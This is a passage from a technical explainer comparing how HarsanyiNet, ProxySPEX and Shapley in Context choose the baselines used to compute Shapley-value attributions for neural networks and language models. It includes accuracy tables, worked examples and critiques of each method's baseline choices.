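Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, designed a network in which the baseline is part of the architecture. Each hidden unit $u$ responds to one set of inputs, $R_u$, and represents a single AND interaction among them. It must satisfy two requirements. Inputs outside $R_u$ must not affect it, and masking any input inside $R_u$ must turn it off:

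$$z_u(x_S) = \begin{cases} z_u(x) & \text{if } R_u \subseteq S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units, $\sum_u w_u z_u(x)$. Each unit contributes $w_u z_u(x)$ to the dividend of its own set and nothing to any other, so sharing the contributions equally gives the Shapley values:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{u:\, i \in R_u} \frac{w_u z_u(x)}{|R_u|}.$$

A HarsanyiNet could reproduce the "not bad" scores with three units that contribute −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 6 for the pair. One run on the full input produces all three contributions, which are enough to calculate the Shapley values. An ordinary network would need four runs.

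To enforce the requirements, each unit takes a weighted sum of selected units in the block below, sets it to zero if any of those units is zero, and applies a ReLU. A single zero therefore turns off every unit that depends on it, directly or through other units. Absent inputs must enter the network as zero, so the first block receives $x - b$, which is zero for any variable at its baseline. Without a defined $b$, no input value would turn the units off.

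Chen and colleagues set the baseline $b$ to zero because an inactive ReLU unit also outputs zero, so the same value can represent "off" throughout the network. For images, they placed an ordinary convolutional layer with a ReLU before the first block. The players are positions in that layer's output, and an absent position has zeros in all its channels. The attributions are for these hidden features, not directly for the pixels.

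The network was compared with Deep ShapNet, an earlier design that also produces attributions in one run. The error is the root mean squared difference from the exact Shapley values.

| Data | Accuracy, HarsanyiNet | Accuracy, Deep ShapNet | Error, HarsanyiNet | Error, Deep ShapNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.16% | 93.85% | 0.00000012 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 89.34% | 73.51% | 0.00000007 | 0.409 |
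| Census income | 84.57% | 84.72% | 0.00000002 | 0.412 |
| Yeast proteins | 59.91% | 59.70% | 0.00000003 | 0.127 |
| TV news | 82.20% | 82.46% | 0.00000006 | 0.239 |

HarsanyiNet's Shapley values are exact except for rounding errors. For images, Chen and colleagues checked this on 12 randomly chosen variables at a time, leaving the rest visible, because computing exact Shapley values for 12 variables takes only 4,096 masked inputs. The restrictions on the network's units probably reduce its accuracy on photographs somewhat, since ordinary residual networks had already exceeded 93% on CIFAR-10 in 2015.

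Zero is the correct baseline for every unit in HarsanyiNet by Ren and colleagues' standard, because it removes each interaction without leaving a smaller one behind. This holds only because the designers built the network around zero, so HarsanyiNet does not help find the right baseline for an ordinary network that is already trained.

### Long documents

Real documents can have hundreds of words, far too many to test every subset. *ProxySPEX* masks random subsets of the words, runs the language model on each masked text, and trains a set of decision trees to predict the outputs. It then reads the interactions off the trees as Fourier terms,

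$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S),$$

and these give the Shapley values:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \text{ odd}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

In the "not bad" example, the Fourier terms are −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair. The pair has an even number of words, so its term drops out of the formula, which gives 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad", as before.

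The method uses $\alpha n \log_2 n$ model calls, and the researchers tested values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 8. A review of 256 words therefore takes between 4,096 and 16,384 calls. SPEX, its predecessor, needed about ten times as many calls for equally accurate predictions. The trees work well because the strongest interactions are usually nested, meaning that when a large set of words has a strong interaction, its subsets with one word fewer usually do too.

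The choice of filler, the value that replaces an absent input, gets much less attention. The main text of *ProxySPEX* describes a mask token, but its appendix reports a token for unknown words in the three text-only experiments. Two of those experiments used Llama 3 models, which have no unknown-word token, so they probably received the filler as fragments of ordinary text. In a fourth experiment, on images with captions, mask tokens replaced absent words and zeros replaced absent image patches, so one set of attributions mixed two kinds of baseline.

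A typical masked text is missing about half its words, far more than in BERT's training. The researchers measured accuracy only on other texts masked with the same filler, so, as with *OperatorSHAP*, a good score does not show how much the attributions depend on the baseline.

*ProxySPEX* also treats parts of the model as players. In one experiment, the players were the 96 attention heads in three layers of a Llama model. Each head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. The researchers set the output of absent heads to zero and scaled up the combined output of the layer's remaining heads to compensate, doubling it when 16 of the 32 heads were present. In another experiment, the players were training images, which need no baseline because researchers can retrain the network without them.

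### Baseline texts

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) compares financial statements with a baseline text in ordinary language. In one example, a company reports "strong earnings" for "this quarter". The baseline drops "strong", replaces "earnings" with "financial statement" and changes "this quarter" to "this year". FinBERT, a model that scores the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1, gives the original 0.94 and the baseline −0.04. The attributions are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "this quarter". If the company reports "stable" earnings instead, "stable" gets 0.57 and "earnings" rises to 0.34.

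A baseline text keeps the masked inputs close to ordinary English, but someone has to write it. Chen and Guo replace "earnings" with "financial statement" in this example and with "item" in another. Some of their baselines simply delete words. For a company described as "a leading AI lending marketplace", a second model gave these probabilities that it belongs to the technology sector:

| Words present | Probability of technology |
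|---|---|
| neither "AI" nor "lending" | 0.24 |
| "AI" | 0.82 |
| "lending" | 0.05 |
| both | 0.56 |

"AI" gets a Shapley value of about 0.55 and "lending" about −0.22. All four versions are readable sentences, so deletion works better here than in "The food was not bad".

Chen and Guo support baseline Shapley with several new axioms. One requires that a phrase not get a negative attribution if replacing the baseline phrase with it never lowers the score, whatever the rest of the text. Baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom because it averages the score changes from these replacements. Like the earlier axioms, this one does not help in choosing the baseline.

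In a larger experiment, GPT-5.2 scored the risks in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10. The players were whole sections of the report, each with its own risk heading. Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report has six such sections, which require 64 scores, one for each combination of sections. Repeating each score 30 times brings the total to 1,920. The bank, which collapsed in March 2023, scored 10. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 of those points, and market and liquidity risks for 2.75.

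The 95% confidence interval for credit risks, 3.92 to 4.15, covers only variation between repeated runs of GPT-5.2, not uncertainty about the baseline. The scale may also distort the attributions, because once a few sections have raised the score to 10, the others cannot raise it further. Wells Fargo, which did not collapse, also scored 10.

Chen and Guo consider two baselines for these reports. An empty text measures how much each section adds to the total risk, and the previous year's report measures what has changed. They consider both valid, for different purposes. The bank examples use the empty text, while the example of Crocs, a shoe company, uses the previous year's report and a different prompt. The examples therefore cannot show how much one company's attributions depend on the baseline.
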